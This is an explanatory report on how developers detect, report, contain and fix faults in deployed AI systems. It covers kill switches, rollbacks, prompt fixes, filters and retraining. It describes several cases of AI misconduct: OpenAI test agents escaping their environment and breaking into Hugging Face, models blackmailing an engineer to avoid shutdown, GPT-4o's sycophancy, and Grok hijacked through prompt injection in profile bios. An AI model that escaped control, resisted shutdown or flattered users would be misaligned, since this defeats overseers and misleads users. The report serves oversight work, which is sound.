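| Criterion | Question for a jailbreak | Question for an accidental fault | Answer for the deletion fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | How much harm does one event do, and can anyone reverse it? | The customer loses a shared folder, for good if there is no backup |
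| Breadth | For how many kinds of attack does it work? | In how many kinds of task and workplace does it occur? | Any workplace where the agent tidies shared folders |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort does an attack take? | How often does ordinary use set it off? | Once in 2 million tasks, or 20 times a day |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the technique? | How long could it continue before anyone noticed? | Until someone next needs the folder, perhaps months later |

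The last criterion is how hard the behaviour is to discover. This makes a jailbreak less dangerous, because fewer attackers will find it, but makes an accidental fault more dangerous, because the fault does damage for longer.

Whatever scale a developer uses, it should decide beforehand which action each grade triggers, as O'Brien and colleagues advise. Acting on the upper end of the estimated rate also makes sense. After four complaints about missing folders, the office agent's developer cannot rule out 50 deletions a day, and each one may be permanent. Requiring a person to approve deletions while engineers investigate would be a small burden by comparison.

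### Who must be told, and when

The law may require a report before the developer has finished investigating. These are the main rules in the European Union, California and New York as of 5 December 2026:

| Rule | Status | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Applies since August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 | A serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
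| EU code of practice for those models | Voluntary | A serious incident involving the model | The same | First report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 73: high-risk systems | In practice waits for the high-risk rules, due in December 2027 and August 2028 | A serious incident | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
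| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Applies since 11 September 2026 | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | The national computer security response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report later |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
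| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A safety incident involving a frontier model | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The dates for high-risk systems come from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that postponed the rules for those systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Developers that want to follow the code of practice can start from a sample policy by METR (2025), an independent evaluator of AI models. The policy is based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter.

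Most of these deadlines run from when the firm becomes aware of the incident or discovers it. So if the deletion of the folders were serious enough to require a report, the developer could not delay that report by putting off a decision, the way a carmaker can under the five-day rule.

The office agent's misdirected files probably wouldn't be serious enough to report in every jurisdiction. SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it defines critical safety incidents narrowly. They include a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophe, and a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Act sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The agent could misdirect 14,600 files in a year without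 coming near that threshold.

European law is broader. The AI Act treats a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident, and a steady leak of personal files might qualify if the agent's model is large enough to fall under Article 55. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software that customers install, so it could apply to the downloaded copies. Its rule on exploited vulnerabilities applies only when there is an attacker, so the developer would instead have to consider whether the misdirected files amount to a severe security incident.

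The clearest duty to report comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which is not specific to AI. An organisation that sends personal data to the wrong person must tell its data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours. The duty falls on the customer that uses the office agent, because the customer normally controls the data. The developer, which processes the data on the customer's behalf, must tell the customer without undue delay. If the risk to the people in the files is high, the customer must tell them too, which partly makes up for recall notices that reach only owners.

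### What Cruise left out

A report that arrives on time can still mislead. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

NHTSA required Cruise to report the crash within a day and to send an update after ten days. Neither report mentioned the dragging, according to the agency's consent order of September 2024. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated at Cruise's request, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging or the attempt to pull over before the company met regulators on 3 October. In those meetings, staff tried to play the full video over poor internet connections and did not describe the dragging aloud.

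The omission concealed the dragging, which was the part of the crash that mattered most for the rest of the fleet. Without that detail, a human driver seemed to be at fault and the robotaxi seemed to have been unable to stop in time. The dragging showed that Cruise's software could misread a collision and move the car with a person trapped underneath. Every Cruise robotaxi ran that software, and in November the company recalled 950 of them to correct it.

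California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. Three penalties in 2024 came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for GM: $112,500 from the California Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million from NHTSA, and $500,000 in a criminal case in which Cruise admitted filing a false report. Losing the permits was much more expensive. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion. GM cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the incomplete reports were not the only reason.

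The office agent's developer could make a similar but less dramatic mistake. It might report that it had corrected the misdirected attachments but not mention that downloaded copies of the agent were still sending two a day. That omission would lead the regulator to close the case too early, even if every sentence in the report were true.

### Whether reporting duties discourage firms from looking

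A firm may prefer not to know about problems it would have to report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits can deter a developer from documenting its models' risks, since a record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". They suspect this is one reason reports of jailbreaks go unanswered. O'Brien and colleagues also worry that a company that pulls a model as a precaution may lose ground to a rival that does not. A deadline that starts when a firm becomes aware of a problem strengthens the incentive not to look. For example, the office agent's developer could delay its duties by not reading a sample of those 40,040 alarms.

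The worry is reasonable, but it concerns liability at least as much as reporting. SB 53 had not yet taken effect when Barton-Cooper wrote to xAI in October 2025, so California's deadline cannot explain the automated reply. Repealing the reporting duties would not remove the fear of lawsuits.

One answer is to require firms to look for problems. The AI Act obliges developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and to track and document serious incidents, so a firm can breach the Act by failing to look. This works only if the regulator can tell a careful search from a token one, which is hard from outside the firm.

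Lawmakers can also make reporting safer. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and under the Cyber Resilience Act, notifying does not in itself increase a firm's liability. American aviation goes further. Since the 1970s, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year. The same leniency might produce fewer reports from developers, because pilots have a stronger personal interest in safe flights than a software firm has in protecting other people's files.

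Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would rely less on the developer's willingness to look for faults. It would take reports from outside researchers, grade them by a common standard, and alert every affected firm and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would allow a limited period for repairs and then help the researcher publish. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988, and in July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. A dated report from an outsider makes it hard for a developer to say that it was unaware of a fault. But the clearinghouse would mostly catch faults that outsiders can reproduce. The evidence of a fault that occurs once in 2 million ordinary tasks is in the logs of whoever runs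 the agent, so somebody there still has to check them.

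## Stopping the harm before a fix exists

Engineers may need days or weeks to find the cause of a fault, and the office agent goes on misdirecting files in the meantime. An interim restriction can limit the damage. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues called such measures "deployment corrections". They wanted partial corrections to be available alongside a full shutdown, because a developer who can only leave a model on or switch it off may hesitate too long.

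The developer does not control all of these measures. In November 2026, Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mapped possible kill switches, which are mechanisms for stopping a system quickly from a distance. The switches exist at several levels, from chips and buildings up to software and networks. The researchers call whoever has technical control at a level the "intervention owner", who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Each level has both narrow and blunt switches. For example, a data centre's operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

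### From one account to a data centre

For the office agent, the measures run roughly from narrowest to broadest. The speeds are estimates that assume someone has prepared the switch and is on duty to use it.

| Measure | Who controls it | How fast it acts | What else it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | Developer or cloud firm, whichever runs the service | Seconds to minutes | All of that customer's work with the agent |
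| Revoke credentials | The service that issued them, or the customer's administrator | Minutes, sometimes an hour or more | Any other program that uses the same credentials |
| Disable a tool | Developer for hosted copies; customer's administrator | Minutes | Every harmless task that needs the tool |
| Limit the rate | Whoever runs the servers | Minutes | Urgent tasks, which wait along with trivial ones |
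| Bar a use | Developer, through its terms and classifiers | Hours for a classifier, longer for a contract | Legitimate work that resembles the barred use |
| Route tasks to an older model | Whoever runs the servers | Minutes if the old model is loaded, otherwise hours | Tasks that only the newer model can do |
| Stop the model | Developer on its own servers, cloud firm on its servers | Minutes | Every customer's work at once |
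| Cut off chips or a data centre | The data centre's operator | Seconds to minutes | Unrelated programs on the same machines |

Suspending an account suits harm that comes from one customer, such as an attacker. It does little to prevent misdirected files, which can happen with any customer. The developer can also cut off every customer except those on an approved list. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a developer brings back an hourly cap on requests but exempts emergency services and energy companies. In another, the developer rejects exemptions because attackers could break into the approved accounts.

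Some products combine several of the narrow measures. One is Agent Kill Switch, made by MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software firm Salesforce. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an operator can halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft promises that the halt will hold even if the agent tries to evade it.

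Disabling a tool is often the best response to an agent's fault. With the delete function off, the office agent could still read, write and file documents without deleting any more folders. The developer could also replace deletion with a move to a bin that keeps everything for 30 days. A rate limit would work less well, because halving the number of tasks would halve the useful work as well as the misdirected files. Rate limits work better against harms that depend on speed, such as thousands of fraudulent messages in an hour, because they give staff time to step in.

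A developer can bar a use by contract only if it knows what its customers do with the agent. It can probably identify a large hospital, but not a small clinic that signed up as an ordinary business. Classifiers can enforce a ban without that knowledge, but they also block people with good reasons for their requests. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the July 2026 break-in with leading hosted models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had to run an open-weight model on its own machines instead.

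Routing tasks to an older model helps only if that model lacks the fault. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer unsure whether it does may have to pull earlier versions too. They also distinguish several kinds of shutdown: removing the model from the market, cutting the power to its servers, destroying it, and barring its return until an independent review. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days in 2022. Few people depended on either by then, but stopping the office agent on the developer's servers would interrupt 30 million tasks a day.

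Cutting off chips or a data centre makes sense mainly when nobody can stop the software in the ordinary way. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that responders may need several broad switches at once, and more coordination between the switches' owners, if an agent has escaped its test environment unnoticed. An operator can already cut the power to a building, but finer hardware controls are mostly proposals. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists kill switches on chips and limits on the connections between chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence. None of these measures would affect copies of the office agent that customers run on their own ordinary machines.

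### What a stop leaves unfinished

Stopping an agent immediately can leave a task half done, which can do more harm than a chatbot's incomplete answer. For example, an agent stopped after paying 60 of 100 suppliers but before recording the payments may pay those 60 again when the service returns. If an office task takes two minutes on average, an immediate stop at any moment would interrupt about 42,000 tasks on the developer's servers.

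The developer can limit this damage by draining the system, which means refusing new tasks while letting current ones reach a safe stopping point. But draining takes minutes, and dangerous tasks may finish too. For the deletion fault, the developer could turn off the delete function at once and drain everything else. Staff will also need a log that records each action before and after the agent takes it, so they can tell which payments went through. A payment system that refuses a second payment with the same reference number would catch many of the remaining mistakes.

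Harm the agent has already done needs separate work, some of it urgent. If a customer's backup system overwrites old copies after 30 days, a folder the agent deleted four weeks ago will soon be gone for good. The developer should therefore ask customers on the first day to preserve their backups, before anyone knows which folders are missing. Misdirected contracts are harder to deal with, because someone has to find each recipient and ask them to delete the file.

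The office agent reaches the mail server, the bank and the document store with tokens, digital keys that those services issue. Switching off the model does not cancel the tokens, so a scheduled job or a thief with a copy could keep using them. Normally only the issuer or the customer's administrator can revoke a token, and some services accept it until it expires. If an agent uses five outside services, the developer may have to contact five firms. Feldgoise and colleagues list who owns a switch and how to contact them among the questions officials need to answer before ordering a shutdown. A developer could keep the same information for every service its agent uses.

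### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had two chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research network, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary.

Late on 4 July an internal server failed under heavy use by the agents. The next day responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials and began closing the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents began escaping again through a different weakness.

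Hugging Face ended the intrusion itself. The agents' last recorded action there was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. This was about four and a half days after their first recorded action. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. The next day, a week after the intrusion had ended, it contacted Hugging Face to have exposed credentials replaced, worked out that its agents were probably responsible, and took its first containment measures.

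The containment of 5 July was quick but narrow. OpenAI shut off one server and one set of credentials, then restarted the tests before the leaders of its response knew how the agents had been communicating. A longer pause would have done little harm, because no customer relied on those tests. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. This is easier to see in hindsight, but a firm could make it a rule to keep a system off until investigators understand what happened, provided nobody outside the firm depends on it.

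O'Brien and colleagues also suggest letting more people stop a system, citing Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to halt the production line. An on-call engineer with that authority might still have let the June test continue, since the obstacle then was the engineers' judgement of the danger rather than a lack of permission.

### Waymo's restrictions on flooded roads and freeways

Waymo has used interim restrictions repeatedly in 2026. Such restrictions are easier to impose for Waymo than for most developers because it decides centrally where each of its cars may drive.

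Waymo's flooding recall followed an incident on 20 April, when an empty car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit, slowed down and drove in. The same day, Waymo restricted all 3,791 cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Four days later, it decided on the recall, although it still had no final fix.

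Despite the restriction, another empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta on 20 May. The Next Web reported that the storm had flooded streets before the National Weather Service issued its flash flood alert. Limits that rely on weather information could therefore easily come too late. Waymo then paused its whole service in five cities (TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*).

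A ban on freeway driving is simpler to enforce because the map shows where the freeways are, but Waymo had more trouble with freeways. After cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational safeguards in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it had new software. It began installing the update on 16 June and started to resume freeway trips on 25 June, 37 days after restricting them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles.

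Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again by autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban stays until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo also stopped freeway driving in its other markets. On 19 November it filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles and had no remedy at the end of the month.

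Nobody reported a collision or an injury in these closed-lane incidents, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). The restriction disrupted fairly little of Waymo's service. Waymo had offered freeway driving in only five of its markets, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), and its cars could still use other roads. Waymo could therefore reasonably have restricted freeway driving again in October, after the first few incidents, but the regulator acted first.

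### People who depend on the system

Stopping an agent can itself do serious harm. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a shutdown could lead to deaths or large economic losses. Users can also suffer when a service keeps running but changes in character. The best evidence of this comes from companion chatbots, although they mostly talk and take few actions.

In February 2023 Luka removed erotic role-play from its companion app Replika, shortly after Italy's data protection authority had ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. Users complained that their companions had turned cold or become someone else. In March Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February. De Freitas and colleagues, in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), studied users' posts and ran experiments, and found that people who felt their companion's identity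 had changed were more likely to mourn it and to think less of the new version. In one of their surveys, users of companion apps reported feeling closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend.

OpenAI faced a similar reaction when it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users had built their work around the old model, and others described losing a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the sudden removal a mistake. The company retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given the size of ChatGPT's audience, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and many of them protested again.

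Social media posts overrepresent the most upset people, so they can't show how common such distress is. They also don't prove that the removals were wrong. In November 2025 several families sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides and delusions. If they are right, the users most attached to the model may also have been among those it put most at risk. A developer removing such a model can still give notice, explain the change, let people save their conversations and direct them to support. In an emergency, the developer may only have time to explain the change.

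### Preparing a fallback

A deployer has more options if it plans for an outage. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree on fallbacks with customers whose work is critical to safety, and to write them into the contract. The fallback might be an older model, ordinary software or a person. They add that for some decisions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, limiting the AI's role from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

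A company that uses the office agent could first sort the agent's tasks by how long each can wait. Calendar entries can perhaps wait a week, but payroll cannot, and a hospital's messages about patients may not be able to wait an hour. For each urgent task, the company needs someone who knows how to do it by hand and has the passwords. It should also rehearse, for instance by switching the agent off for a morning each quarter, because after a year or two of relying on the agent, staff may have forgotten how to run payroll without it.

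The backup should not share the main system's weak points. An older model from the same developer is useless if the developer's servers are down or a government order covers both models. A second supplier avoids this problem but may lack capacity if thousands of customers turn to it on the same day. Customers on a cloud platform may have to build the switch to a backup themselves, as those on Amazon Bedrock do. Hugging Face recommends testing an open-weight model before an incident and having it ready on the customer's own machines. That would have helped customers during the 19 days without Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, though an open-weight model might have been a poor substitute for demanding work.

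Outages can also affect many people besides the customers who signed the contract. The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 grounded flights and delayed operations in hospitals. Some companies already ask AI vendors for ways to stop or limit the systems they buy, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. They could ask for a tested fallback in the same contract.

### One more day of running against one day of outage

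The developer of the office agent can compare the options in money, at least roughly. On its own servers the agent handles 30 million tasks a day, misdirects about 30 files and deletes about 15 folders. The other figures are assumptions:

- A misdirected file does $5,000 of harm on average, and a deleted folder $10,000.
- A task that does not get done costs the customer 50 cents.
- A person needs ten seconds to approve an action, which costs 10 cents, and catches nine errors in ten.
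- One task in ten sends an attachment, and in 1% of those two contacts share a name. One task in 500 deletes a folder.
- The older model has neither fault but fails at one task in 100 that the current model can do.

| Measure for one day | Remaining harm | Cost of the measure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the agent running | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Approve every attachment and every folder deletion | $30,000 | $306,000 | $336,000 |
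| Approve folder deletions only | $165,000 | $6,000 | $171,000 |
| Approve folder deletions, and attachments where two contacts share a name | $30,000 | $9,000 | $39,000 |
| Route all tasks to the older model | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Stop the agent | $0 | $15,000,000 | $15,000,000 |

Shutting down completely would cost 50 times as much as running for another day. Requiring approval for every attachment, an obvious first response, would cost slightly more than doing nothing. The cheapest measure becomes available only once engineers discover that shared names trigger the fault. Until then, the developer could require approval for deletions, or use the older model if the developer is confident that it lacks both faults.

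In general, stopping is worthwhile if

*p* × *h* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of harm per task, *h* the average harm when it happens and *c* the loss from a task not done. For misdirected files, *p* is one in a million and *c* is 50 cents, so the average file would have to do more than $500,000 of harm to justify a full stop. If customers had fallbacks that cut their loss to 5 cents a task, the threshold would fall to $50,000. The answer can also differ between customers. A hospital that puts the harm from a lost medication folder at $5 million faces an expected loss of $2.50 per task from the deletion fault. It should stop using the agent if it cannot restrict deletions, unless its average task is worth more than that.

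These sums treat a dollar lost by a customer or a stranger the same. A developer might reasonably give more weight to the loss of the client whose contract went to the wrong person, because the client, unlike the customer, didn't choose to use the agent and doesn't benefit from it. If the developer counted the client's loss double, approving every attachment would cost less than doing nothing.

The risk of a rare disaster can also reverse the result. A fault with a one-in-a-billion chance per task of doing $10 billion of damage would cause an expected $300 million of harm a day, 20 times the cost of the outage. In that case the developer should stop the agent, even if nobody has been hurt yet.

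The same figures are useful for deciding whether a stop should be automatic. OpenAI told Congress in September 2026 that its staff had 30 minutes to check whether an alert was genuine, and that it was working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. Half an hour of the office agent's ordinary faults costs about $6,000, while half an hour of outage costs about $310,000, so a person should check the alert first. Half an hour of the billion-to-one fault costs $6.25 million, so an automatic stop would save money overall if more than one alarm in 20 were genuine.

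## Choosing the fix: rollback, new instructions, a filter or retraining

While an interim restriction limits the damage, the developer has to choose a remedy. It can restore an earlier version, rewrite the agent's instructions, add a classifier as a filter, or retrain the model. The quick remedies mostly leave the underlying tendency in place, so firms often use one while they prepare another.

### Rollback

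Rollback is the obvious choice when an update introduces a fault. It needs no new training, and the developer already knows how the earlier version behaves in real use.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

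*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gave a fuller account. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. People often like to be agreed with, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

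OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on the same thumbs-up ratings, so this one was likely to favour the fault that the training had introduced. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test before release measured it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI released the new version anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

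By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. It ended about four days after the release was complete.

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce small updates and their known limitations. The promise to act on impressions may be the hardest to keep, since a manager under pressure to release can more easily defend a good A/B result than a tester's unease.

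A rollback also removes whatever was good in the update. OpenAI lost its improvements to memory and its fresher data, at least for a while, and another firm's rollback might reopen a security hole that the update had closed. The earlier version may also have the same fault. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April, and after the rollback it still planned to change its training and system prompts to reduce sycophancy.

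### When no safe earlier version exists

Rollback can't fix a fault that has been in the product since its first release. If every version of the office agent confuses contacts who share a name, restoring last month's version won't help. Rollback also won't stop a newly discovered jailbreak that works on both old and new models.

Anthropic found a fault of this kind in 2025, when it put models from several developers in fictional dilemmas and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 models largely to a gap in their safety training, nearly all of which consisted of chat conversations without tool use. An older model trained in the same way would probably have had the same gap.

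A developer may also not know when a fault began, and would then have to test the older versions. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure for each version. Even a version that passes may no longer work with the agent's current tools or stored memory.

### New instructions

Editing the system prompt is quick and cheap, but an instruction only makes a behaviour more or less likely. If the office agent were told to ask about shared names and did so 95% of the time, it would still misdirect two files a day.

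In 2025 the company then called xAI repeatedly changed the prompt, or instructions, for Grok, a chatbot that publicly answers posts on the social network X. In February users found that someone had altered Grok's answers about who spreads misinformation so that it would not name Elon Musk, xAI's owner, PolitiFact reported. On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. The company blamed unauthorised prompt changes both times, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), and in May it restored the earlier wording. It also promised to review every prompt change, keep a monitoring team on duty around the clock and publish the prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub (heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*).

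These measures did not prevent a worse failure in July. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Late on 7 July, an update to other code reactivated a set of old instructions, and Grok posted antisemitic messages, some praising Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI paused the chatbot, according to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. A review of prompt edits alone could easily have missed the instructions because they returned through a code update.

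xAI looked for the cause by removing parts of the prompt and testing the results. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the three lines that it identified. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. Matching a post's tone is harmless under a joke but dangerous under an extremist's rant, so a tester who tried the lines on ordinary posts might have seen nothing wrong. The company deleted the old code and published the new prompt. Yet the line about not being afraid to offend was missing from the history of prompts that xAI had already published, as Willison noticed. Outsiders can check a fix to a prompt only if the published prompt is the one in use.

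On 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours working on Grok's system prompt without success, because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*). He expected the next model to be better.

The next release, Grok 4, also had prompt problems. When users asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. When they asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme about its own antisemitic posts. xAI added an instruction that answers "must stem from your independent analysis", according to Willison. Grok 4's instructions also permitted politically incorrect statements, although xAI had just removed that permission from Grok 3 (The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*). A developer that corrects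 one version's prompt therefore needs to check the prompts of its other versions.

Other people's text can also interfere with a system prompt. In August 2026, Grok posted false accusations against Musk. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) attributes the posts to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. Three days earlier, IBTimes UK had reported that users had exploited the biographies on their X profiles. A developer can tell a model to ignore such instructions, but the model may not follow that instruction either. Keeping the biographies out of the model's input would be more reliable.

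### Filters

A new filter may take days or weeks to build and test, because it needs examples of the harm and of harmless work that resembles it. Anthropic's fix for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 included a new classifier.

Like a monitor that searches logs, a filter raises mostly false alarms if the harm is rare, and each one can block legitimate work. Suppose attackers start to use the office agent for fraud, so that one task in 10,000 is harmful. A filter catches 99% of the harmful tasks and wrongly flags 0.5% of the benign ones. On each day:

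- 40,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 4,000 tasks are harmful, and the filter blocks 3,960 of them.
- 39,996,000 × 0.005 ≈ 200,000 benign tasks also get blocked.
- 3,960 ÷ (3,960 + 199,980) ≈ 2% of the flags are right.

In general, if *p* is the share of tasks that are harmful, *t* the share of harmful tasks caught and *f* the share of benign tasks flagged,

share of flags that are right = *pt* ÷ (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

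Small changes to the example show which of these numbers matter most:

| Change to the example | Harmful tasks blocked | Benign tasks blocked | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,960 | 199,980 | 1.9% |
| The filter catches 99.9% of harmful tasks | 3,996 | 199,980 | 2.0% |
| It flags only 0.05% of benign tasks | 3,960 | 19,998 | 16.5% |
| Harmful tasks are ten times as common | 39,600 | 199,800 | 16.5% |
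| A second filter checks every flag and confirms 95% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones | 3,762 | 4,000 | 48% |
| The filter checks only the 1% of tasks that could do this kind of harm | 3,960 | 1,980 | 67% |

Catching more of the harmful tasks hardly changes the share of flags that are correct. Checking fewer tasks helps most, but the developer must know where the harm occurs, for instance only in messages to people outside the customer's company. Adding a second filter also helps, though 238 harmful tasks a day then get through instead of 40. The 2% in that row is optimistic, because the benign tasks that one filter wrongly flags are the ones another is most likely to flag too.

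A filter can be worth having even if most of the tasks it blocks are harmless. If each wrongly blocked task costs the customer 50 cents, the total is about $100,000 a day, so the filter pays for itself if the average harmful task it stops would have done more than about $25 of damage. However, wrong blocks affect some users more than others. Security staff, whose ordinary work resembles an attack, may find the agent useless, as Hugging Face's security staff did in July 2026. The developer can reduce this problem by asking the user to confirm a flagged task instead of blocking it, but that would not stop a malicious user.

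The 99% figure also depends on who is trying to get past the filter, because attackers look for requests it misses and repeat them. Anthropic pays outsiders to find such gaps in its classifiers and has built an automated system to do the same. Its goal was for the system to match or exceed all the paid participants combined. After comparing the two on its biological-weapons classifiers, Anthropic concluded in October that it had met this goal (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026)).

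A filter does not make the model any less capable of the harm, so a customer who removes the filter from a downloaded copy brings back the original fault.

### Retraining

Only retraining changes the model's own tendencies, and it usually takes the longest. Anthropic released the Claude 4 models in May 2025 and found the blackmail problem around the same time. Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to receive Anthropic's full set of new training methods, came out in November.

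Retraining a model on cases like the ones it failed can work much better when the examples include reasons for behaving well. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague. They generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted the temptation. The rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, or to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

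Training on these dilemmas did not, however, reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider the method risky because it makes the fault harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

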